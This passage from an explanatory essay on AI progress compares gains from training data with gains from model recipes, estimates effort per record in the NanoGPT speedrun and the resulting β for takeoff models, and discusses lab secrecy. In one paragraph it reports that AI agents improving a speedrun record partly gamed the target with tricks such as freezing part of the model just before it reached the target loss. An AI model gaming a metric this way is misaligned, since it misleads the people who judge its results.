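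Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3 also trained on more text, so the comparison is not clean. Millidge also points to spending on human-written examples and labels. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply them, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI laboratories.

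"High quality" in this argument means close to the tasks that developers want models to do, including benchmarks. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a student whose parents have prepared them for an exam since birth. Llama 2 may still know more than Qwen3 about subjects that nobody tests, such as old internet forums.

The argument is therefore about benchmark scores. It can be true even though Gundlach and colleagues explained most of the previously estimated progress without appealing to better data, because those estimates measured loss on standard text collections. Better training data improves that loss much less than it improves benchmark scores. One of Gundlach's co-authors made a similar point in a LessWrong discussion of Millidge's essay, adding that the relation between loss and task performance is poorly understood.

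According to Millidge, developers scaled up models and improved data from 2022 to 2024 but left the core architectures and training methods essentially unchanged. Both then began to change again, with latent attention, reinforcement learning and Muon. Millidge suggests that model design may contribute more as the easy gains from data run out. If so, the lack of design changes in those years does not show that ideas for new designs had run out, because developers were making improvements where they were easiest. The dates are rough, though, since DeepSeek published both fine-grained experts and latent attention in 2024.

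Millidge offered no measurements but proposed testing a 2022 recipe against a 2025 recipe by training both with equal compute on 2022 data and on 2025 data. Patel and Han ran a larger version of this experiment a year later.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered set of web pages.

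The experiment worked as follows:

1. For a given recipe and text collection, they trained models of several sizes at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They picked the best size by its loss on held-out text from the same collection.
2. They scored the models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.
3. They compared how much compute the older and newer versions needed to reach the same score.

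All models used GPT-2's tokenizer and sequences of 2,048 tokens. Patel and Han tuned the peak learning rate for most recipes and used Ai2's published settings for OLMo-2.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data: OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe: GPT-2 to OLMo-2 | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | About 15× | 1.57× |

The 15× figure is the yearly joint gain compounded over six years. Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data once each at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variance in scores, so they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

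The compute gains are not independent in the same way. Multiplying the 12.0× gain from data by the 3.7× gain from the recipe gives 44×, three times the measured joint gain. If both separate gains start from the 2019 versions, a developer who already had the 2025 data would gain only about 1.25× more from the 2025 recipe, while one who already had the 2025 recipe would gain about 4× from the data. Data therefore gives the larger gain in either order, but only narrowly when the recipe is updated first. Scores can still add up, because equal steps in score need not require equal multiples of compute.

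The gain from data also depends on the test. Training on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include patents, legal opinions and medical papers, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such text helps little with simple questions in ordinary English, and that quite different data would help on a programming benchmark. They also expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales, because it contains far more text.

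The estimated gain from recipes is less certain than its error bars suggest, because the researchers could tune only a few settings. The estimate also leaves out gains from better tokenizers and more efficient inference, and sequences of 2,048 tokens are too short to measure the benefits of long contexts. Small runs also understate the value of recipes that mainly keep large runs stable, although even at this scale Patel and Han's implementation of GPT-3's recipe had gradient spikes on the Pile.

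The 3.7× gain from model design also excludes mixture-of-experts, because OLMo-2 is a dense model. The scaling law by Tian and colleagues implies a gain of about 3.6× at 10¹⁹ FLOP for a sparse design with fine-grained experts. If that gain combined fully with the others, model design would reach about 13×, slightly more than data. The combined gain would probably be smaller, but the claim that data contributed three times as much as model design holds only for dense models.

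### Better text and better use of text

Gundlach (2026) argues in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that much of the apparent gain from data comes from how developers use it. The evidence is Andrej Karpathy's replications of GPT-2, trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, with fewer than 30 billion tokens, compared with about 100 billion for the original. He matched the smallest GPT-2 with fewer than 10 billion, a reduction of about 10×.

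But OpenAI had gone through its small dataset perhaps ten times, while Karpathy's models saw most text only once. Karpathy also chose a better ratio of text to parameters. OpenAI could have made part of the saving by collecting more web pages of the same kind. Gundlach estimates that data quality alone gave a saving of about 2–4×, and that quality and better use of the data together gave about 10× or more. These figures come from a single benchmark, which FineWeb-Edu may happen to suit.

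This reply is weaker against the later experiment, in which Patel and Han chose the best model size separately for each combination. By the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText contains more than that, so repetition can explain little of the 12×. The rest of the difference from Gundlach's 2–4× probably comes from the benchmarks and from more recent filtering.

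In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of data quality in larger models by training a standard transformer with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The table shows average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Dataset | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama | 2023 | 35.3 |
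| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 44.1 |

DCLM-Baseline is the team's own dataset. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu with twice as many tokens still scored only 41.9, so the gain between these two datasets from the same year is more than 2×. A model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 48.9, almost the same as Llama 2's 49.2 after 2 trillion tokens, and beat Llama 2 by five points on MMLU. It was nearly the same size as Llama 2 and used one-seventh of the compute. This comparison somewhat overstates the new data's advantage, because Llama 2 had trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, a point at which further text adds little.

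The improvement came mostly from a simple filter. The researchers trained a small text classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half instruction-style answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. They then kept the 10% of web documents that most resembled the answers and posts. Using Wikipedia as the model of good text instead lowered the score from 41.0 to 35.7. More elaborate filters, including one that asked a language model whether each document was useful, did worse than the simple classifier.

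The researchers also found that human judgments of quality were of limited help in choosing training data. This agrees with *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), which found that filters improved performance, but by an amount that was hard to predict from the dataset's characteristics. As with SwiGLU, people relied mostly on trial and error to find what worked.

A classifier trained on question-and-answer text may also favour documents that resemble the tests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that this kind of filtering improves performance on tasks but does not necessarily make a model better at predicting high-quality text. Test questions in the training data are a less likely explanation for the gains, because the score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7, when the *DataComp-LM* researchers removed the overlaps they could find with MMLU.

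### Filtering for larger models

A strict filter discards most of the web, which matters more as developers train on more text. To test how much it matters, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of different sizes on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of that sample. They trained each model for as long as it helped, repeating the text when necessary.

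Small models did better with filtered text, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. Larger models even benefited from extra documents with their words shuffled. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" near each other, and a large enough model can apparently learn from that without confusing it with normal text.

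To estimate when this would matter in practice, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between unfiltered text and RefinedWeb's filters with samples of up to 10 billion tokens. They then extrapolated to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, 24,000 times the size of their largest sample. For that pool, they predicted that the unfiltered text would outperform the filtered text at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is scarce.

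The gain from filtering therefore probably shrinks as compute increases, whereas the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows. The best filter also becomes less strict. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Filters like RefinedWeb's would keep about 31 trillion tokens of the 240-trillion-token pool, enough for roughly one pass. The more strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline has only 3.8 trillion, so the same training run would need almost nine passes. The 12× gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP is therefore likely too high for current models, though filtering still helps them.

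### The cost of matching GPT-2

The falling cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 offers another way to compare data with other improvements. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, his nanochat project trained a comparable model for $73, about 1/600 of the cost. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown of this reduction in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

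| Source | Byrnes's guess | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Optimizations for the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

These numbers are guesses, chosen to multiply to 600, and Byrnes says the breakdown has not had close scrutiny. But they agree fairly well with the experiment Patel and Han published seven months later, in which data contributed 12× and recipes 3.7×. Nanochat's target score also measures knowledge and reasoning, and its educational training text is well suited to both.

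The hardware figure is easier to check. Gundlach puts the improvement in computing per dollar from 2019 to 2024 at about 11×, which would leave about 55× for everything else. But that calculation assumes an Nvidia H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, a peak it reaches only with 8-bit numbers or by skipping zeros in specially prepared matrices. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the peak is half as high and the improvement is about 5.5×, close to Byrnes's 6×. That leaves roughly 100× for software of all kinds, or 1.9× a year.

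### Gains from post-training

None of these comparisons includes post-training, which produced many of the largest improvements since 2024. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated the gain from training models to reason at length before they answer. They fitted a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o.

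Ho and Berg estimate that a model without reasoning training would need about 9 times as much training compute to match a reasoning model on GPQA Diamond. Their estimates for other benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude models range from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. They think reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the original models. However, they had to guess which original model each reasoning model was built from, and some benchmark questions may have been in the training data.

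Part of the gain comes from spending more compute on each answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length, it produced 10 to 20 times as much text. Ho and Berg estimate that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10× would be roughly 3× from each. A developer pays for the longer reasoning every time the model answers a difficult question. Gains also vary by task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement.

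A gain of around 10× from one change is larger than the gain from any measured refinement of the transformer block. It came seven years after the transformer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all the large improvements came early. But it is a single step, and there is no reliable yearly rate of post-training gains to compare it with. Epoch AI's essay on software progress, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists only a few estimates for post-training. Davidson and colleagues usually found gains of 5× to 30× for individual methods, and Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3× a year without explaining it. Developers publish too little about the compute they use for post-training for anyone to estimate a trend.

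The gain from reinforcement learning is hard to estimate, and missing data is only part of the reason. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, so it may do little or nothing below a certain scale. The gain also depends on earlier training and on how well the model handles tasks unlike those it practised, and there is no standard way to measure the latter. The gain most likely grows with scale, but no published curve shows how fast.

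Estimates that mix pretraining and post-training vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how the least training compute used to reach each score on a benchmark index falls over time. A LessWrong commenter objected that newer models are more likely to target benchmarks and to use reasoning training. Whether to count reasoning training is partly a matter of definition, since it is itself an improvement. But the estimate counts only training compute and leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use to produce longer answers, so newer models look more efficient than they are.

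### Why distillation flatters small models

Distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher), is another reason to distrust such estimates. The student may learn from text and solutions the teacher writes, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. After "She poured herself a cup of", ordinary text supplies only the word that came next, such as "tea". The teacher also supplies the probabilities of "coffee" and "water", so the student learns more from each example.

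An early case was DistilBERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute. Its apparent efficiency depends on whether one counts the teacher's training. If training the teacher costs 100 units and each student costs 3:

- Counting only the student, the gain is 33×.
- Counting the teacher and one student, the total is 103 units, so there is no saving.
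- With ten students, each costs 13 units including its share of the teacher, and the gain is 7.7×.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to train a student model to a capability that its teacher already has. Studies of training efficiency usually count only the student's training compute and leave out the teacher's. Distillation does much less for the most capable models, because they have no better teacher to learn from.

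One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that distillation should give only a one-time benefit, because later student models improve along with their teachers. Inventing the method did give a one-time benefit, but the cost of reaching a given score keeps falling as developers train better teachers.

A June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast uses distillation to argue that data is the main source of progress. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and a rival can copy data through a public interface but not training tricks. This evidence is weak because rivals can also learn from published designs, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have described many of theirs in detail.

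### Whether data work can be fished out

Choosing training text is a research problem, and *DataComp-LM*, which addresses it, has 59 authors and reports 416 baseline experiments. Data work can therefore suffer from fishing-out like any other research, and it also depends on a stock of text that can run out.

In the *DataComp-LM* comparison, scores rose by 2.7 points from C4 (2019) to RefinedWeb (2023), then by 7.2 points from RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline (2024). Results therefore showed no sign of slowing by 2024. However, nobody recorded the effort behind each dataset, and the faster progress may have come from larger teams. The average gain of 1.51× a year between 2019 and 2025 does not show whether gains slowed toward the end.

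Some older ways of improving training data have clearly lost their value. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and other selected sources raised the score of a smaller model trained on C4 by 2.2 points but lowered the score of one trained on DCLM-Baseline by 1.2, apparently because DCLM-Baseline's better filter had already captured the benefit. Multiplying the gains from successive data improvements would therefore overstate progress, as it would for refinements of the transformer block.

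The supply of text sets a separate limit. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the internet holds 200 trillion to 500 trillion tokens, 6 to 15 times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Much of that text is poor quality. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web archive. Patel and Han describe progress from better selection as using up a finite stock, since even a perfect filter can only find the best text that already exists.

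Developers can get around this limit by having models write new text or by paying people to write it. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, so their experiment does not measure how far it extends the supply. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow AI research without stopping it. For instance, if AI systems discover a new technique, no textbooks will cover it, but the systems could use some compute to generate millions of examples.

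Purchased data makes research returns harder to estimate. When a laboratory pays doctors to write thousands of worked examples, its models improve because it spent more, even if its researchers had no new ideas. Estimates that measure research input only by the number of researchers omit this spending and attribute the whole gain to them. Millidge guesses that spending on data may be growing as fast as spending on compute, at 3–4× a year, but nobody has compared it with the resulting improvements.

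In data research, small tests seem to predict the results of larger ones well, which is an advantage over much work on model design. In *DataComp-LM*, ten data-selection methods' scores on models with 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.96 with their scores on models five times as large. The smaller test took 240 hours on an H100 chip and the larger one 3,700. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could therefore make rapid progress on data by trying many options. Small tests are less reliable when the larger run has to repeat its text, because a strict filter that performs best on a small model can then do worse than other filters on a large one.

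## The cost of each improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun

Hardly any of the gains described so far come with a record of the effort behind them, so they can't show directly whether improvements have come to take more work. The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that produced the Muon optimizer, is an exception. Each record comes with its code and usually an explanation of the idea. Researchers at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, used this history to estimate how much each contribution gained and how many hours it took. They found that the hours needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same from early 2025 to spring 2026. Over the whole contest the hours rose more than tenfold, but only if the estimate leaves out the time spent on published research that contestants borrowed ideas from.

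### The contest and its records

Contestants train a language model on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.28, roughly the level of the smallest GPT-2. They use eight H100 chips, and the model is allowed about 124 million active parameters. They can change almost everything else, including the architecture, the optimizer and the low-level code. The shortest training time wins.

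When measuring progress in frontier models, people can mistake larger budgets for better methods. These rules prevent that because nobody can set a record by buying more chips. Some records still came from improvements made outside the contest. A new version of PyTorch, the software library that contestants use, once cut the time by 2.4%.

The speedrun started in May 2024 with a 45-minute run. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the later records and adds a much faster one.

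| Date | Training time | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (baseline) | 2,700 seconds | 1× |
| January 2025 (record 19) | 188.5 seconds | 14× |
| April 2026 (record 82) | 81.2 seconds | 33× |
| Before Brunborg's method | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| October 2026 (Brunborg's method) | 6.7 seconds | 403× |

METR's estimates of effort end with record 82, so they do not cover the last two rows.

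### Borrowed and invented ideas

In April 2026, METR sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Imported ideas, which contributors took directly from a paper or a software library, made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas, which needed substantial changes, sped it up by a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by a factor of 1.6. On a log scale, imported ideas account for more than half of the total speedup and invented ideas for about a seventh.

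Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records were inventions. Most of the early records brought the contest up to date with published research, for example by adding rotary embeddings and QK-norm, and record 12 gained 30% by switching to a newly released library for computing attention. Among the later inventions, paired-head attention cut training time by 3.1%, and extra learned vectors for pairs of neighbouring tokens cut it by 5.3%.

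Most of the inventions gave small speedups. Muon alone made training about 1.35 times as fast, while the other 19 or so together made it roughly 1.2 times as fast, or about 1% each. But the categories are subjective, since a researcher assigned them with the help of an AI model, and it is hard to distinguish adapting from inventing. For example, the extra vectors for token pairs count as an invention even though they combine an idea from 2017 with one from DeepSeek.

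Setting a record should take much more work once contributors run out of published ideas to copy and have to find their own, even if new ideas are no harder to find than before. A rise in the work per record between the early and late parts of the contest is therefore weak evidence of fishing-out unless one also counts the work behind the published ideas.

### Estimating the hours

In July 2026, METR estimated the effort behind the records in two ways. It first interviewed two prolific contributors, who gave figures for six of their records.

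| Record | Idea | Reduction in time | Hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Mixing each token's embedding into the next | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | A more accurate version of Muon's main step | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | Selective weight decay | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | Changing the batch size during training | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | Predicting several tokens at once | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | Paired-head attention | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
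| Total | | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

METR then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion for every record and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed, including failed attempts. The estimates averaged 10 hours per 1% improvement. On the six records in the table, the model's total was 37% below what the contributors had reported, so METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, which raises the average to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs $2,500 after rounding. The uncertainty in the correction factor alone gives a range of about $1,600 to $3,900.

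By this method, the contest took about 1,650 hours of work up to April 2026, worth $250,000. The first $50,000 of work produced all the improvements up to record 19, at about $200 per 1% improvement. The other $200,000 of work cut the training time from 188.5 to 81.2 seconds. Speed more than doubled over that second period, but the cost per 1% improvement showed no clear trend.

The sizes of the records are consistent with this. Going by Brunborg's list, the 28 records after record 21 cut the time by an average of 1.2% each, and the next 33 by 1.4%, so contributors were not settling for smaller and smaller gains. In the interviews, the last three records took fewer hours per 1% than the first three (13 against 20), though six records are too few to establish a trend.

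The hours are the least reliable part of the estimate. The contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and the finished code shows little of that work. For record 46, the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, while the model estimated about 7. If later records needed more failed attempts, the model's estimates could easily have missed the increase.

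The estimate omits about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking about and discussing ideas, equal to nearly a third of METR's total for the whole contest. It also omits the work of people who tried to set a record and never succeeded. A 1% improvement therefore costs more than $2,500, but the omissions would hide a rising trend only if the missing share grew over time.

Computing costs matter less here than at a large laboratory. Each of the two contributors used about $3,000 to $4,000 worth of chip time across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Hours of labour therefore measure effort better in this contest than in most pretraining research.

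Both contributors also said that their tools and intuition improved with practice, while the remaining ideas became fewer and harder to find. A stable cost per 1% could therefore reflect some fishing-out offset by growing experience. METR found the stability surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

### What the costs imply for β

In the idea production equation, the effort needed for a 1% improvement is proportional to A^β, where A is now the training speed. Two costs at two speeds therefore give

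β = ln(ratio of costs) / ln(ratio of speeds)

METR calculates that after record 19, the speed roughly doubled at a constant cost, so the ratio of costs is about one and β is about zero.

A crude estimate for the whole contest is very different. The cost of a 1% improvement rose 12.5-fold, from $200 to $2,500. Speed rose about 15-fold between the 45-minute baseline and the three-minute mark, where the higher cost began. This gives β = ln 12.5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.93, which is strong fishing-out.

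But the $200 covers only the work of adding existing ideas to the contest's code, not the earlier work of inventing them, as with rotary embeddings and the attention library. METR estimates that inventing an improvement takes about eight times as much effort per 1% as importing one (roughly 16 hours against 2). Multiplying the cost of the early records by eight raises it from $200 to $1,600 per 1%. The increase to $2,500 is then only 1.6-fold, and β falls to about 0.16.

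This calculation treats $200 as the cost at the start and $2,500 as the cost at 15 times the speed, although each figure is an average over a long stretch of the contest. A better method uses cumulative spending. The effort needed to reach speed A from the baseline is proportional to (A^β − 1)/β, and we can choose β to match spending of $50,000 at 14× and $250,000 at 33×. With the eightfold charge, the two amounts become $400,000 and $600,000.

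| Treatment of the early, mostly borrowed ideas | β, crude calculation | β, from cumulative spending |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cost only | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| Eight times the recorded cost | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The better method raises both estimates, which now fall on opposite sides of β = 1, the threshold in the simple takeoff model. The calculation therefore depends most on how one counts borrowed ideas.

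The period after record 19 fits a β of 0.27 better than one of 1.9. The cost of a 1% improvement jumped around the time contributors ran out of published ideas, then stayed level. If β were 1.9, the cost should have risen about fivefold between record 19 and record 82, and an increase that large would probably show up even in METR's rough data. If β were 0.27, the cost would have risen by only about 25%, which could easily go unnoticed in them.

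The factor of eight is still only a guess at how much work went into the borrowed ideas. It comes from the model's estimates of hours, and it treats every early record as borrowed, although Muon was invented in the contest. Many later records also borrowed ideas, and counting the work behind those would raise β again. However, developing the attention libraries probably took far more work than a typical speedrun invention, and if the right factor for the early ideas were 12.5, the rise in effort per improvement would disappear. But the whole field uses those libraries, so only part of the work behind them should count toward the contest.

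A small team can take ideas from other people's papers with little effort until it catches up, and then each new idea suddenly takes more work. Someone in the field has to do the original research, so an estimate of the whole field's returns to research should include that effort.

### The records since April

The nine records after record 82 cut the time by an average of 2% each, bringing it to 67.6 seconds. Two much larger improvements followed. The first combined several changes, including fewer layers, lower-precision arithmetic and a large table of learned vectors for short token sequences, and cut the time by 41% to 39.9 seconds. The second, Brunborg's method, cut the remaining time by 83%.

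Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. The table lists the tokens that most often followed a given sequence. The language model receives these tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with text that repeats only occasionally, which small models rarely memorize. For example, the test data contain passages from *Moby-Dick* that appear at most five times in the 37 billion tokens. The hints reduce the model's loss on such passages from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the total gain, however, comes from more ordinary phrases.

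The method made training about six times as fast, a slightly larger speedup than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined. At 16 hours per 1%, a gain of that size would have taken about 2,850 hours, well above METR's estimate of the time spent on the entire contest up to April. One person is very unlikely to have spent that long on a single record, so the hours needed per 1% almost certainly fell sharply.

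It is less clear how far this result applies to language-model research in general. Predicting words from counts of earlier sequences is an old technique, and it helped here partly because the rules limit active parameters but not lookup tables. A large model trained on trillions of tokens has already learned many of these sequences, so it would probably gain much less. Still, the result is a reason not to extrapolate from a long run of 1% improvements. Contributors had spent more than a year refining one kind of design while a different approach offered a sixfold gain.

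### Yearly progress and transfer to larger models

Gundlach used the contest to estimate progress since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. Many of the early records reproduced advances made before the contest, so Gundlach spread the roughly 30-fold gain up to early 2026 over seven years, which gives about 1.6× a year. Architecture changes accounted for the largest share of the gain. Nearly all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations, and faster software contributed only about 1.1×. Within the contest, speed grew at about 2× a year between January 2025 and April 2026.

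The estimate of 1.6× a year may be too high for larger models. It implies a gain of about 6.8× between 2019 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply only 2.85× for the same years. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only at one scale and that contributors have tuned their methods too closely to the target, although the experiments may also have missed some innovations. Brunborg's list has clear examples of such tuning. One record gained 0.6% by matching a software limit to the number of documents typically found in FineWeb, and another gained 0.4% by ruling out impossible next tokens during the final test.

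Other ideas from the contest have transferred well, most notably Muon. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the recent improvements to nanochat, Karpathy's low-cost replication of GPT-2, originated in the speedrun. Gundlach also found that the gains were only slightly smaller for a model with 1.5 billion parameters than for one with 124 million, though even the larger model is tiny by current standards.

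Poor transfer to other models could also hide fishing-out. The methods imported early on included some that had already proved useful in larger models, while some later records exploit details of the contest's dataset and target loss. If a smaller share of recent gains transfers, a 1% improvement that is useful outside the contest now takes more effort to find, even if a 1% improvement within it does not.

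### How much AI agents have contributed

AI agents have also searched for improvements, with modest early results. METR had six models try to improve on record 78, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for model use and chip time. Repeated checks showed that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were only random variation. METR estimated that people would have needed $2,500 to $3,750 to match the two successful models' gains.

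The agents mostly adjusted settings. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. Some of the rest came from tricks such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target loss. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that cheaper experiments would have produced much larger gains.

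A separate track of the speedrun lets contestants change only the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of time. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs on this track. Their best run took 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents were good at combining and tuning methods that people had already published, but when their instructions required new ideas, none of those ideas worked. Staff intervened about 100 times, often just to check on progress.

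Newer models do much better on the same track. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which compares 18 models, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps and closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. The published percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600, so Fable 5 removed about 17% of the steps. This track is newer than the main contest and has had less tuning, which probably leaves more easy gains. Some models may also remember published solutions, as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did when METR asked them about old records on the main track.

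## Research that laboratories do not publish

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun publish their code, so outsiders can estimate how much effort each record took. The companies with the strongest models publish far less, and several have become more secretive since 2023. Their unpublished work could include a steady supply of new ideas, a growing number of failed attempts per success, or both. By comparing models, outsiders can set loose limits on how much better the secret methods can be, but they can learn almost nothing about how much effort it took to find them.

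### What companies stopped disclosing

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it disclosed the model's size and the amount of training text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 only as a transformer-style model that OpenAI pretrained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute and the way it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced in February 2025, *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* attributes part of the model's improvement to new techniques for training large models on data derived from smaller ones.

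Google DeepMind, whose parent company's researchers invented the transformer, also became more cautious about publishing. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported stricter vetting of papers there in spring 2025, citing seven current and former scientists. An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the laboratory reportedly held back results in which Google's models did worse.

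A fixed six-month delay would barely change the long-run rate of published progress. Published work would appear to stall once, when the policy began, and then continue half a year behind. Papers that are never published are a bigger problem, and DeepMind's share of the field is large enough for its unpublished papers to matter. In 2022 it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures in Sifted.

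*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The drop is partly due to changes in the index, because the researchers rewrote many indicators in 2025 and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, and some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously given. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025.

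Training data and training compute are among the topics companies disclose least about. The index also has indicators for how much compute a company uses, including for experiments, and how it divides compute among its teams. A study of fishing-out would need these figures.

Developers of open models score above the overall average, and IBM leads the index with 95, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential, average only 30. Most of the indicators cover matters such as data sources, labour, risks and use, so a developer can score low and still be open about design. DeepSeek, for example, describes its model designs in detail, as does Moonshot. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader listed 15 techniques from the reports on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including predicting several tokens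 at once and having a model rephrase training text. One of the paper's researchers replied that it covers only innovations up to 2023. Some of the progress missing from such studies is therefore public but not yet measured.

### How secrecy biases the evidence

Unpublished improvements make progress look slower than it is, especially in studies that add up the gains from known ideas. Studies that compare released models avoid part of this problem, since a secret improvement still raises a model's score. However, these studies also need to know the model's training compute. If outsiders guess twice the true figure, they will judge the model half as efficient as it is.

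Unpublished failures make research appear to take less effort than it does. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Suppose a laboratory tests 20 ideas, spends half a researcher-year on each, and publishes only the one that still works in a large model. Finding that idea took ten researcher-years, but the paper describes only half a researcher-year of work.

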